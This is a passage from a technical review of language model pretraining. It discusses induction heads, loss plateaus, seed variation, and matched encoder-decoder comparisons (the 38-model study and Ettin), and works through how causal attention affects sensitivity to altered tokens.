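1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at "soup" now also records that "miso" came before.
2. In a later layer, at the second "miso", the induction head searches for a position that records "miso" as its previous token. It finds the first "soup".
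3. The induction head copies the identity of that token forward, which raises the probability of "soup" as the next word.

A single layer is not enough because the first "soup" and the second "miso" share no information until the first head has acted (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random tokens that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues used repeated random sequences to identify the heads.

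The change came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The loss in Chen and colleagues' masked models dropped at a similar point, between 2.6 and 3.9 billion input tokens, calculated from their batch size and text length. (Their tables give 13 million tokens for 100,000 steps, but the same settings imply 13 billion.) With 15% masking, those models had made only 0.4 to 0.6 billion predictions by then. The two groups' models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that the amount of text determines the timing.

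Olsson and colleagues' main hypothesis is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They rated the evidence for it as follows:

| Evidence | Small models with attention layers only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads form when in-context learning improves | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
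| A change of architecture shifts both together | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |

The architectural change makes step 1 unnecessary. A key is the vector at a position that attention heads search for, and the modified models mix each key with the one before it:

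$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and the function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. With this help even a one-layer model developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. For large models the case rests mainly on timing, with as few as 15 snapshots per training run. Other mechanisms that combine heads across layers could have formed in the same window.

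*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from larger models. Disabling all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, and severely impaired that of a 3-billion-parameter model. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. Because the sequences were synthetic, the result doesn't show how much in-context learning on ordinary text depends on these heads.

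Induction heads also form without the causal objective. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found them in small masked diffusion models, where the first layer records both neighbours of each token and the second uses them to find an earlier match for a masked position.

### Why the loss stalls and then drops

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied sudden drops in loss on a task small enough to inspect fully. A one-layer causal Transformer receives 16 numbers and must output the first one, followed by the sum of each adjacent pair modulo 17. For an input that starts 3, 5, 14, the output starts 3, 8, 2. During training, the loss stays flat and then falls suddenly.

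During the plateau, the model copies the first number correctly but tends to repeat one token for the rest. The vectors at different output positions become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Attention improves gradually, and its weight on the two numbers that matter for each sum grows well before the loss drops.

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention weights directly. Multiplying the weights at the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and limited the peak similarity to about 0.6, while multiplying them by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. Training with the final attention weights already in place removed the plateau, but starting with the final feed-forward layer or embeddings did not. Learning where to attend was therefore the bottleneck, though the researchers do not establish why it is slow.

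They found the same near-parallel vectors early in the training of full-size causal models. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, the average similarity between vectors was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Sudden drops in loss also occur outside next-token prediction. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) describes one in a BERT model that learns to fill in missing entries of a matrix. An attention bottleneck would also fit the findings on grammar heads and induction heads, where a new attention pattern appears with or before the gain in ability.

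### Differences between training runs

Pythia is a family of causal models with public checkpoints from throughout training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the existing five, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each seed determined both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Average accuracy was similar across seeds except in two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, both of which had sudden spikes in the loss.

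Runs with similar accuracy could still give different answers. The group measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. The peak came near the time when induction heads usually form. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a related pattern in models' output probabilities. Runs converged sharply, diverged sharply and then slowly converged again, but smaller models never completed the last stage. Frequent tokens and function words converged more reliably than rare tokens and content words. Early agreement may partly reflect the runs' shared reliance on word frequency.

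Some abilities also appear in only some training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that scores across seeds can form two clusters, one high and one low. A researcher who trains one model per size may then see a breakthrough only because the larger model's run landed in the high cluster. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sudden gains in the Pythia models to when a run learns the attention pattern a task needs.

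Seed variation also makes small differences hard to interpret. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by 0.5 points in average task score but by 1.6 points on BLiMP. By that standard, the 13-point BLiMP loss from suppressing syntactic attention is large, but the one-point gain from suppressing it briefly could easily be chance. The new runs in *PolyPythias* are all causal, so they can't show whether masked pretraining gives more consistent results.

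### Whether the course of training affects robustness

The evidence on stopping early comes from *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), which compared RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text. In the fine-tuning data, a grammatical feature and a surface feature, such as the presence of a particular word, predicted the label equally well. Even models with little pretraining represented both kinds of feature, but a preference for the grammatical one began to appear only with more than a billion words. Models pretrained on less text were more likely to rely on the surface feature. A model stopped early might do the same, although a short run on a large corpus is not equivalent to a full run on a small one. The experiment covered only the masked objective.

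The idea that avoiding an early simple solution improves robustness has even less direct support. Chen and colleagues cite research that links a strong preference for simple features to poor robustness, but they tested their own models only on masked loss, GLUE and BLiMP. BLiMP can't replace a noise test, because a model scores well on BLiMP by reacting to a small change that makes a sentence ungrammatical, and on a noise test by ignoring changes that shouldn't matter. The briefly suppressed model's output probabilities were further from the standard model's than two standard runs were from each other, but nobody has measured whether it handles typos, synonyms or a new source of texts better.

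The way induction heads work suggests two weaknesses. A typo in the first "miso" would spoil the match the head relies on. Exact repetition can also mislead a model on undamaged text. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that predictions of "Potter" got worse during the phase change, because the model now predicted "Dursley" again. They did not test damaged text. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) traces typos, replaced tokens and shuffled tokens through the attention heads of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, but it compares model sizes and families, so it does not show the effect of training time.

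Some models learn to handle one kind of altered input only after pretraining. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on prompts split into single characters instead of the usual tokens, with the text itself unchanged. The pretrained versions of OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 could not produce coherent answers, but versions with further training could. Much of the improvement came from the first stage of that training, supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Testing a pretrained model on such prompts therefore doesn't show how well the finished model will handle them.

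No experiment appears to have tested checkpoints from before and after either jump on noisy text, adversarial inputs or shifted data. Such a test would also have to report accuracy on clean data, because an early checkpoint can be robust simply because it ignores context. For example, a model that predicts words only by their overall frequency makes the same predictions whether the context is intact or scrambled.

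## Matched encoders and decoders in the 38-model study and the Ettin suite

Most encoders and decoders that researchers compare also differ in size, training text and training schedule. Two projects from 2025 removed most of these differences. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models on the same texts in the same order. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues trained Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders, on up to 2 trillion tokens. In both projects the attention pattern changes along with the objective, so the results reflect the combined effect of both. The projects agree on most points but seem to disagree on whether a developer who needs an encoder should start from a decoder.

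### Design of the 38-model study

The models have 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. Fifteen of them form the core of the study, with one causal model and four masked models at each size, the latter trained with masking rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Another 17 come from experiments on dividing training between the two objectives, including some shorter single-objective runs for comparison. The last six continue training from a finished model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues presented the results at ICLR 2026.

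Each core model trains for 42,000 steps (weight updates) of about 2.4 million tokens each, or about 100 billion tokens in total. The training data is English web text selected for educational value. The learning rate rises over the first 2,000 steps, stays constant, and falls over the last 2,000.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on datasets in four categories: classification (sentiment, paraphrases and MNLI), entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations), question answering (marking the answer in a passage) and retrieval (ranking texts by relevance to a query). Each run used bidirectional attention and lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples. They tried six learning rates and five seeds for each model and dataset, for a total of more than 15,000 runs. They published the average score over the seeds at the learning rate that did best on validation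 data.

### The early lead of the causal objective

The causal models did better early in training. These are the scores of the 610-million-parameter models, with the causal model first and the masked model (at a 40% rate) second:

| Step | Classification | Entity recognition | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 73.6 / 68.2 | 89.5 / 86.8 | 26.9 / 17.0 | 47.8 / 30.6 |
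| 5,000 | 78.6 / 72.5 | 91.2 / 89.4 | 34.3 / 27.9 | 65.2 / 54.5 |
| 10,000 | 80.6 / 81.4 | 92.1 / 91.3 | 38.6 / 38.3 | 71.0 / 66.3 |
| 20,000 | 82.7 / 85.6 | 92.6 / 92.0 | 40.8 / 48.4 | 75.6 / 76.2 |
| 40,000 | 83.5 / 86.4 | 92.7 / 92.0 | 42.0 / 57.9 | 76.1 / 79.3 |

The causally trained models led on classification and question answering until about step 10,000 (24 billion tokens), on retrieval until nearly step 20,000, and on entity recognition until the end of training.

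The number of predictions could explain much of this lead. At a 40% masking rate, a masked model needs 5,000 steps to make as many predictions as a causal model makes in 2,000, about 4.7 billion. At those step counts, the causal and masked models score 73.6 and 72.5 on classification, 89.5 and 89.4 on entity recognition, and 26.9 and 27.9 on question answering. Only retrieval differs clearly, with 47.8 for the causal model and 54.5 for the masked one.

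Later in training, the masked model seems to gain more from each prediction. At step 20,000 it has made fewer predictions than the causal model had at step 10,000, but it scores 5 points higher on classification and almost 10 points higher on question answering. This comparison is confounded because the masked model has also processed twice as much text by then.

The final scores at each size, again with the causal model first and the 40% masked model second, were:

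| Parameters | Classification | Entity recognition | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | 82.8 / 84.9 | 92.2 / 92.1 | 39.3 / 49.4 | 72.8 / 75.8 |
| 610 million | 83.6 / 87.0 | 92.7 / 92.2 | 42.1 / 62.8 | 76.2 / 79.6 |
| 1 billion | 82.7 / 88.2 | 92.5 / 92.5 | 44.5 / 70.3 | 78.7 / 80.0 |

Much of the large gap in question answering comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, in which a model fills a blank in a statement with a name from a news passage. The 610-million-parameter causal model scored 0.4 on it, against 39.9 for the masked model. The average gap was 21 points across all three question-answering datasets and 11 points without ReCoRD.

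The widening gap in classification comes mostly from MNLI, where the causal models scored 74.6, 75.5 and 71.9 in order of size. On movie-review sentiment, the largest causal model almost matched the masked one, with 92.5 against 92.9. The fine-tuning procedure may be partly responsible for the largest causal model's lower MNLI score, since it would be odd for a larger model to have learned less about how two sentences relate. The 1,000 fine-tuning steps covered less than a tenth of MNLI's training examples, and the causal models had to adapt to a new attention pattern in that time. The study did not include causal models fine-tuned with causal attention, which would have shown how much changing the attention pattern affected the scores.

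### The best masking rate depends on the task

Wettig and colleagues found that larger models do best with higher masking rates. The 38-model study broadly supports this, but also finds that the best rate differs between tasks. Raising the rate from 20% to 50% improved retrieval scores at every model size, from 74.7 to 77.0 for the smallest model and from 79.2 to 82.0 for the largest. The same change lowered the smallest model's question-answering score from 51.7 to 48.7.

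In the two larger sizes, some scores dip in the middle of the range. The 1-billion-parameter models scored 68.4, 62.0, 70.3 and 69.6 on question answering at the four rates. Each rate had only one pretraining run, so the dip at 30% could be chance, although it appears at both sizes.

The group used a 40% masking rate for its remaining experiments as a compromise. Those experiments use the 610-million-parameter model, which scored better with a 20% rate in every category except retrieval, so the masked baseline in the experiments below is not the strongest available.

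### Causal training followed by masked training

Since the causal objective is better early and the masked objective is better late, a natural idea is to use them in that order. The researchers divided a fixed number of steps between the two, switching the objective and the attention pattern together while the learning rate was still at its peak. With 42,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter models scored:

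| Share of steps with the causal objective | Classification | Entity recognition | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

The model with 25% causal training scored highest in every category. It still leads everywhere when compared with the masked model at a 20% masking rate, though its classification lead shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.3. The result for 75% causal training is perhaps more surprising, because 10,000 masked steps after a long causal phase were enough to roughly match a model with 42,000.

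The benefit of the causal phase is probably more than a head start, at least up to 100 billion tokens. Longer training should erase a head start, as it nearly did in retrieval, where the advantage of the 25% split fell from 5.0 points with 12,000 total steps to 0.3 with 42,000. But in question answering the advantage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 points, and in classification it showed no steady trend.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also report that models with a causal phase are less sensitive to the masking rate. But that test used 40,000 causal steps and only 2,000 masked ones, so the masking rate applied to only about 5% of training. That alone could explain the lower sensitivity, so the result doesn't show that the causal phase caused it.

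In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) repeated the comparison in Turkish. They trained a 149-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps, either with the masked objective throughout or with the causal objective for the first quarter and the masked objective for the rest. Small classifiers on the frozen vectors did about equally well, averaging 78.6% for the masked model and 79.2% for the two-stage model. But in retrieval with the raw vectors, the two-stage model ranked the relevant text in the top ten for 26.3% of queries, compared with 9.9% for the masked model.

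The researchers link this to the geometry of the models' vectors. A single direction accounted for 28% of the variation among the masked model's vectors but only 12% among the two-stage model's, so cosine similarity distinguished texts better with the two-stage model. The researchers used one seed, and their run was short enough to fall within the period when the causal objective has its largest advantage in retrieval. Their comparison also left out training for retrieval, which usually corrects this kind of geometry.

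A causal phase can also help an encoder that has already finished pretraining. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted existing encoders to biomedical text. They trained the encoders with the causal objective, then returned to the masked objective for a tenth as many tokens. A control group used the masked objective throughout, with the same data and computing time. The average scores were:

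| Encoder | Biomedical text before the return phase | Masked throughout | With causal detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 150 million parameters | 10 billion tokens | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French, 350 million parameters | 25 billion tokens | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English, 150 million parameters | 10 billion tokens | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| English, 150 million parameters | 50 billion tokens | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| English, 350 million parameters | 50 billion tokens | 77.9 | 78.7 |

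The French encoders had been trained on little biomedical text before, while the English ones had probably been trained on some. This could explain the larger French gains if the causal objective mainly helps encoders learn faster from unfamiliar text.

Touchent and de la Clergerie also looked for where the change occurred. In the lowest eight of 22 layers, the two kinds of model differed more than nine times as much as two masked models with different seeds. Freezing these layers during the causal phase eliminated the benefit, while freezing the next seven instead preserved it. The models' vectors still differed after a masked phase as long as the causal one.

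In an additional test, they hid a medical fact in a long document and used the encoder's frozen vector to detect it. Accuracy was 62.2% with the detour and 51.6% without. Guessing would give 50%, so the encoders without the detour hardly detected the fact. None of these tests used damaged text. The findings of Voita and colleagues suggest that a damaged word disturbs a masked model most in its lowest layers, so a lasting change there could improve or reduce robustness to noise.

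### Mixing the two objectives

A model can also alternate between the objectives throughout training. In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) trained GPT-BERT this way, using one set of weights for both objectives. The model predicts each masked token from the position just before it, as a causal model would, so the output at position $k$ always predicts token $k+1$. Switching objectives therefore only requires changing the input tokens, the tokens to predict and the attention pattern.

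They trained 119-million-parameter models with different proportions of the two objectives, using a corpus of 100 million words. At about 31 billion tokens per run, each model passed over its text well over a hundred times. They then tested every model with both attention patterns:

| Share of masked training | MNLI, causal attention | MNLI, bidirectional | BLiMP, causal attention | BLiMP, bidirectional |
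|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.5 | 80.2 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| 6% | 79.9 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| 50% | 81.3 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 83.9 |
| 94% | 81.0 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 84.4 |
| 100% | 80.5 | 84.1 | 66.6 | 84.3 |

A small share of the other objective makes a model more versatile. A mostly masked model gains more than 10 points on BLiMP under causal attention when 6% of its training is causal. On MNLI, though, the best mixture beats pure masked training by only 0.1 points, which is too small a difference to suggest that mixing improves classification.

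Masked training also improved causal prediction. The evenly mixed model had a causal loss of about 2.5 on held-out text, compared with about 2.6 for the purely causal model, despite having half as much causal training. Repetition of the training text may be the reason, since only the masked objective provides new predictions on each pass. The gain might therefore be smaller for a model that sees each text only once.

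The first row of the table is also relevant to the 38-model study. Charpentier and Samuel's causal model lost nothing on MNLI when they fine-tuned it with bidirectional attention, but a causal model in Artetxe and colleagues' experiments lost an average of almost nine points across six tasks. The effect of switching attention patterns apparently varies a lot with the set-up, so it is hard to say how much switching lowered the causal scores in the 38-model study.

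Charpentier and Samuel lowered the masking rate from 30% to 15% during training. In a smaller version of the experiment, removing this schedule lowered the MNLI score by 0.7 points. Ettin's encoders also train at 30% for most of the run and 15% at the end.

### Ettin's paired models

Ettin pairs encoders and decoders at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair share architecture, data and training schedule. The recipe follows ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder that updates BERT's architecture. Training has three phases: 1.7 trillion tokens of mixed web text, code and other sources, then 250 billion tokens of better data with longer texts, and finally 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate. The 1-billion-parameter models trained on a third as much text because the group lacked computing time.

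Weller and colleagues compared the pairs on MNLI and on ten tasks from the usual test suites for decoders, such as completing a passage or answering trivia questions. The models did these ten tasks without fine-tuning. To make an encoder generate text, the researchers put three mask symbols at the end of the input, let the model fill the first one, and repeated this.

| Parameters | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Generative tasks, encoder | Generative tasks, decoder |
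|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

The encoder scores higher on MNLI at every size, and the decoder scores higher on the generative average. Weller and colleagues emphasise that the 400-million-parameter encoder, at 91.3, beats the 1-billion-parameter decoder, at 89.9. But that decoder was trained on only a third as much text. A fairer comparison is between the 150-million-parameter encoder, which scores 89.2, and a decoder with more than twice as many parameters and the same amount of training, which scores 88.2.

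Results vary across the tasks in the generative average. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 400-million-parameter encoder scores 35.6 and its paired decoder 33.6. The paper also reports that the encoder leads on SciQ, another science test, but two columns in its detailed results seem to have been swapped, since elsewhere it gives the decoder 91.8 and the encoder 65.6. Apart from SciQ, the decoder's largest leads are in trivia (18.3 to 6.4) and in choosing how a passage continues (54.3 to 46.8).

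The MNLI gap is much smaller in Ettin than in the 38-model study, where the 1-billion-parameter causal model was 12.5 points behind. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned the Ettin models far more thoroughly, trying 160 combinations of settings per model, with up to four passes over the MNLI data, and reporting the best score. This fits the suspicion that short fine-tuning put the causal models in the 38-model study at a disadvantage, though the two projects also differ in data and length of pretraining.

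### Converting a decoder into an encoder

Many of today's best text encoders began as decoders, because the large models available are decoders. Both projects tested this kind of conversion by taking a finished causal model and training it further with a masked objective and bidirectional attention.

In the 38-model study, the converted model scored 88.4 on classification after 22,000 masked steps, compared with 87.5 for a masked model given the same amount of additional masked training. The converted model was also slightly ahead on entity recognition and retrieval, but it was still a point behind on question answering.

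In Ettin, the outcome depended on the task. Converted decoders improved on retrieval at every size and nearly caught up with the encoders, reaching 41.4 against 42.2 at 400 million parameters. On MNLI they hardly improved at all. The table includes the opposite conversion, in which an encoder trains further with the causal objective:

| Parameters | Encoder | Encoder converted to decoder | Decoder | Decoder converted to encoder |
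|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 87.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 |

At every size, models trained first as encoders and then as decoders did better on MNLI than models trained in the reverse order. The first objective, which covered about 98% of training, mattered more than the second. Larger models show a similar effect on generative tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the encoder that became a decoder averaged 52.2 on these tasks, against 59.0 for a model trained only as a decoder.

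The conflict between the projects is therefore mostly about MNLI. They converted their models in very different ways:

| | 38-model study | Ettin |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pretraining | about 100 billion tokens | about 2 trillion tokens |
| Longest conversion | 52 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Conversion relative to pretraining | 52% | 2.5% |
| Masking rate in conversion | 40% | 15% |
| Masked predictions in conversion | about 21 billion | about 7.5 billion |
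| Where the model predicts a hidden token | at its own position | one position earlier |
| Masked model used for comparison | 52 billion tokens of further training | no further training |
| MNLI, converted against masked | 84.0 against 83.3 | 87.6 against 91.3 |

(The Ettin column gives the amounts for models up to 400 million parameters and the MNLI scores for the 400-million-parameter ones. The 1-billion-parameter models had about a third as much of each kind of training. The scores for the 38-model study come from the 610-million-parameter models.)

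Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of pretraining. They argue that a model trained on only 100 billion tokens still benefits from the causal objective's faster start, and that this benefit disappears with longer training. They did not test this explanation, and the 38-model study only partly supports it, because the gain from a causal phase shrank with longer training in retrieval but not in question answering.

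Conversion length is the only factor that has been tested directly, in the 38-model study. After 2,000 masked steps, or about 5 billion tokens, the converted model scored 78.2 on MNLI, compared with 82.9 for a masked model with the same additional training. After 12,000 steps it had almost caught up, at 83.1 against 83.2, and after 22,000 it was ahead. So a short conversion left the converted model behind in that study too, and Ettin's conversion was even shorter than the 2,000-step one relative to the pretraining before it.

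It isn't known whether the conversion's absolute length matters or its length relative to pretraining. The 2,000-step conversion raised the MNLI score by 2.7 points. Ettin's conversion included about four times as many masked predictions, yet the score of its 400-million-parameter decoder fell by 0.6 points. If only the number of predictions mattered, Ettin's conversion should have helped. Either long causal pretraining makes a model harder to change, or something else in the procedure is responsible. For instance, thorough fine-tuning may already provide much of the benefit that a conversion adds when fine-tuning is short.

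No experiment has isolated the effect of the masking rate or the position of the prediction. In the 38-model study, changing the masking rate made little difference to the results of a brief masked phase after causal training, but the lowest rate tested was 20%, and the researchers had not yet lowered the learning rate when that phase began. GPT-BERT shows that predicting masked tokens one position earlier can work well, but Charpentier and Samuel did not compare this with the ordinary method.

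Researchers could use Ettin's public checkpoints, saved every 8.5 billion tokens, to test the effect of the amount of pretraining directly. They could apply the same 50-billion-token conversion to a decoder saved after 100 billion tokens and to one saved near the end of training. If Weller and colleagues are right, the early decoder should come much closer on MNLI to an encoder with the same total amount of training.

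Touchent and de la Clergerie started from encoders, so their detour experiment does not settle the question. It shows that a causal phase can still be useful after long masked pretraining. This is compatible with Ettin's finding that a brief masked phase after long causal pretraining does little on MNLI.

### Gender bias in Ettin

Weller and colleagues also used the matched pairs to compare gender bias. They tested the models on WinoGender, a set of sentences that each mention an occupation and contain a pronoun, such as a sentence about a nurse with "he", "she" or "they". Each model had to choose the pronoun in a subset of sentences balanced between male and female stereotypes. Encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than decoders. Both kinds of model preferred male pronouns to female ones, decoders slightly more strongly. Larger models generally chose female pronouns more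 often.

The training data were identical, so the difference must come from something else, possibly the objective, the attention pattern or the scoring method. The researchers had encoders fill a masked position, but for decoders they compared the probabilities of whole sentences with different pronouns. Pronoun choice also does not measure robustness, because it shows a model's preference when nothing in the sentence determines the answer.

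WinoGender's standard task is closer to a robustness test. The model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and changing "he" to "she" should not affect the answer. The 400-million-parameter encoder was right in 68.8% of sentences with female pronouns, 70.8% with male and 71.2% with neutral ones. The standard errors are about 3 points, so these differences could be chance. Its paired decoder was also consistent, at 54.6%, 55.8% and 55.4%, but a model that mostly guesses will be about equally accurate with any pronoun. After the encoder was converted to a decoder, its overall accuracy fell from 70.3% to 54.0%, near the 50% expected from guessing, while its MNLI score fell by only 1.9 points.

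### Fine-tuning stability is not robustness to altered text

In the clearest robustness result from either project, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that fine-tuning scores for the 610-million-parameter models varied less after causal pretraining than after masked pretraining. A developer who can try only a few learning rates is therefore less likely to get an unusually poor result from a causal model.

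The causal model's low spread is only useful if its scores are good, and on ReCoRD it was very consistent because it scored close to zero every time. Its advantage in consistency also seems to be across learning rates more than across seeds. With each model at its best learning rate, the 95% margins across seeds on MNLI were 0.22 points for the causal model and 0.16 for the masked one. On a movie-review dataset they were 0.39 and 0.62, so neither objective was consistently more stable. Ettin's published MNLI scores can't add to this evidence because they are the best of 160 runs.

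Stability in fine-tuning also does not imply robustness to altered text. A stability test compares fine-tuning runs on the same test texts, so it doesn't measure how a trained model handles changed texts, as a noise test does. If 20 fine-tuning runs each produce a classifier that labels 90% of reviews correctly, the procedure is stable, but every one of those classifiers might fail when a reviewer writes "not godo" instead of "not good". Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test damaged text, so their result gives no reason to expect causal models to handle typos better.

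Both groups released their models, but nobody appears to have published a test of either set on noisy text. The closest recent evidence is *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), which compares encoders with generative language models at detecting events in Bangla text. The encoders did better on clean text, but their scores fell more when the text contained spelling errors or mistakes from automatic speech transcription. Adding noisy examples to the training data narrowed the difference considerably. The models differ in size and training data as well as objective, so the study can't show which of these made the encoders more fragile.

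## How causal attention changes the effect of one altered word

Attention carries the effect of a changed word to other positions in the text, and the attention pattern limits how far that effect can spread. There are no published noise tests of matched encoders and decoders, so the evidence on this point comes from theory and from experiments on causal models.

### Where a change can spread

Suppose a typo turns "The soup was not good" into "The soap was not good". In a causal model, the vector at "The" stays the same in every layer, and the vectors at the other four positions can change. If the typo instead turns "good" into "food", only the last vector can change. With bidirectional attention, either typo can change all five vectors. In a text of $n$ tokens, a change to token $i$ can alter the vectors at $n-i+1$ positions under causal attention and at all $n$ under bidirectional attention.

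The readout determines how much this matters. If a causal model predicts from the last token's vector, every word can affect the prediction. If it predicts from the average of all five vectors, "soap" can affect four of them, but "food" only one.

### A worked example

A tiny network makes it possible to calculate the sensitivities. Take the four tokens "soup was not good" and two attention layers. Each position attends equally to every position it is allowed to use, and there are no residual connections or other transformations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace influence through such layers by multiplying their attention matrices. Under causal attention, both layers here have the matrix

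$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix},$$

where row $i$ gives the shares that position $i$ takes from each position.

After the first layer, the vector at "soup" consists entirely of "soup", the one at "was" is half "soup", the one at "not" is a third "soup", and the one at "good" is a quarter "soup". In the second layer, the last position takes a quarter of each of these vectors. The weights of the four tokens at the last position are therefore:

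- soup: $\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{25}{48} \approx 0.52$
- was: $\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{13}{48} \approx 0.27$
- not: $\tfrac14\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{7}{48} \approx 0.15$
- good: $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac{3}{48} \approx 0.06$

Under bidirectional attention, every vector is already an even mixture after the first layer, so each token has a weight of 0.25. A token's weight is also how sensitive the output is to a change in that token. If the input vector for "not" changes by some amount, the last output changes by 15% of that amount under causal attention and by 25% under bidirectional attention.

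Averaging the outputs makes the causal network's weights even more uneven. The first output depends only on "soup", so the average gives "soup" a weight of 0.72 and "good" a weight of 0.02. The two words that express the reviewer's opinion, "not good", have a combined weight of only 0.08.

### What residual connections and learned attention change

In a real Transformer, residual connections keep part of every vector at its own position. The table shows the example without residual connections, and with residual connections that give the input and the attention output equal weight:

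| Residual | Attention | Readout | soup | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | causal | last token | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| none | causal | average | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| none | bidirectional | either | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| half | causal | last token | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| half | causal | average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| half | bidirectional | last token | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
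| half | bidirectional | average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In a model with residual connections whose output is read from the last token, that token has the most influence on the output, whether attention is causal or bidirectional. Under causal attention, the first token has the second most influence, and tokens in the middle of the text have the least.

Learned attention makes the effect of an edit much harder to predict, because the attention weights depend on the words. A trained head might give "not" nearly all of its attention when it processes "good". If a typo turns "not" into "now", the head may attend to another word instead, so the typo can change both the attention weights and the content the head passes on. The feed-forward layers can then amplify or dampen the result. The table therefore shows a tendency built into the architecture, which training can strengthen or override.

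### Bias towards the start of a text

The tendency grows with depth. In the example without residual connections, the weight of "soup" at the last position rises from 0.52 with two layers to 0.85 with four and 0.99 with eight. Wu and colleagues prove that this happens even when the attention is not uniform. For any position $i$ and any token $j$ after the first, the weight after $t+1$ layers satisfies

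$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\epsilon\big)^{t},$$

with constants $C$ and $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. As layers accumulate, all the weight ends up on the first token, whatever the text says. The reason is that softmax never makes an attention weight exactly zero. Each layer therefore shifts some influence towards the start, and causal attention gives it no way back.

The proof covers networks with one attention head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward layers. It also assumes that the query and key weights, and the products of the value weights, stay bounded. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but does not prevent it. If the first $K$ tokens form a prefix that all positions can attend to, the influence converges on the whole prefix, and each prefix token keeps some of that influence.

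Positional encodings, which give the model information about word order, can counteract the bias. One type lowers the attention score by $m$ for every token of distance. In a single layer, this favours nearby tokens. Over $t+1$ layers, the influence of a token $x$ positions back is of the order of

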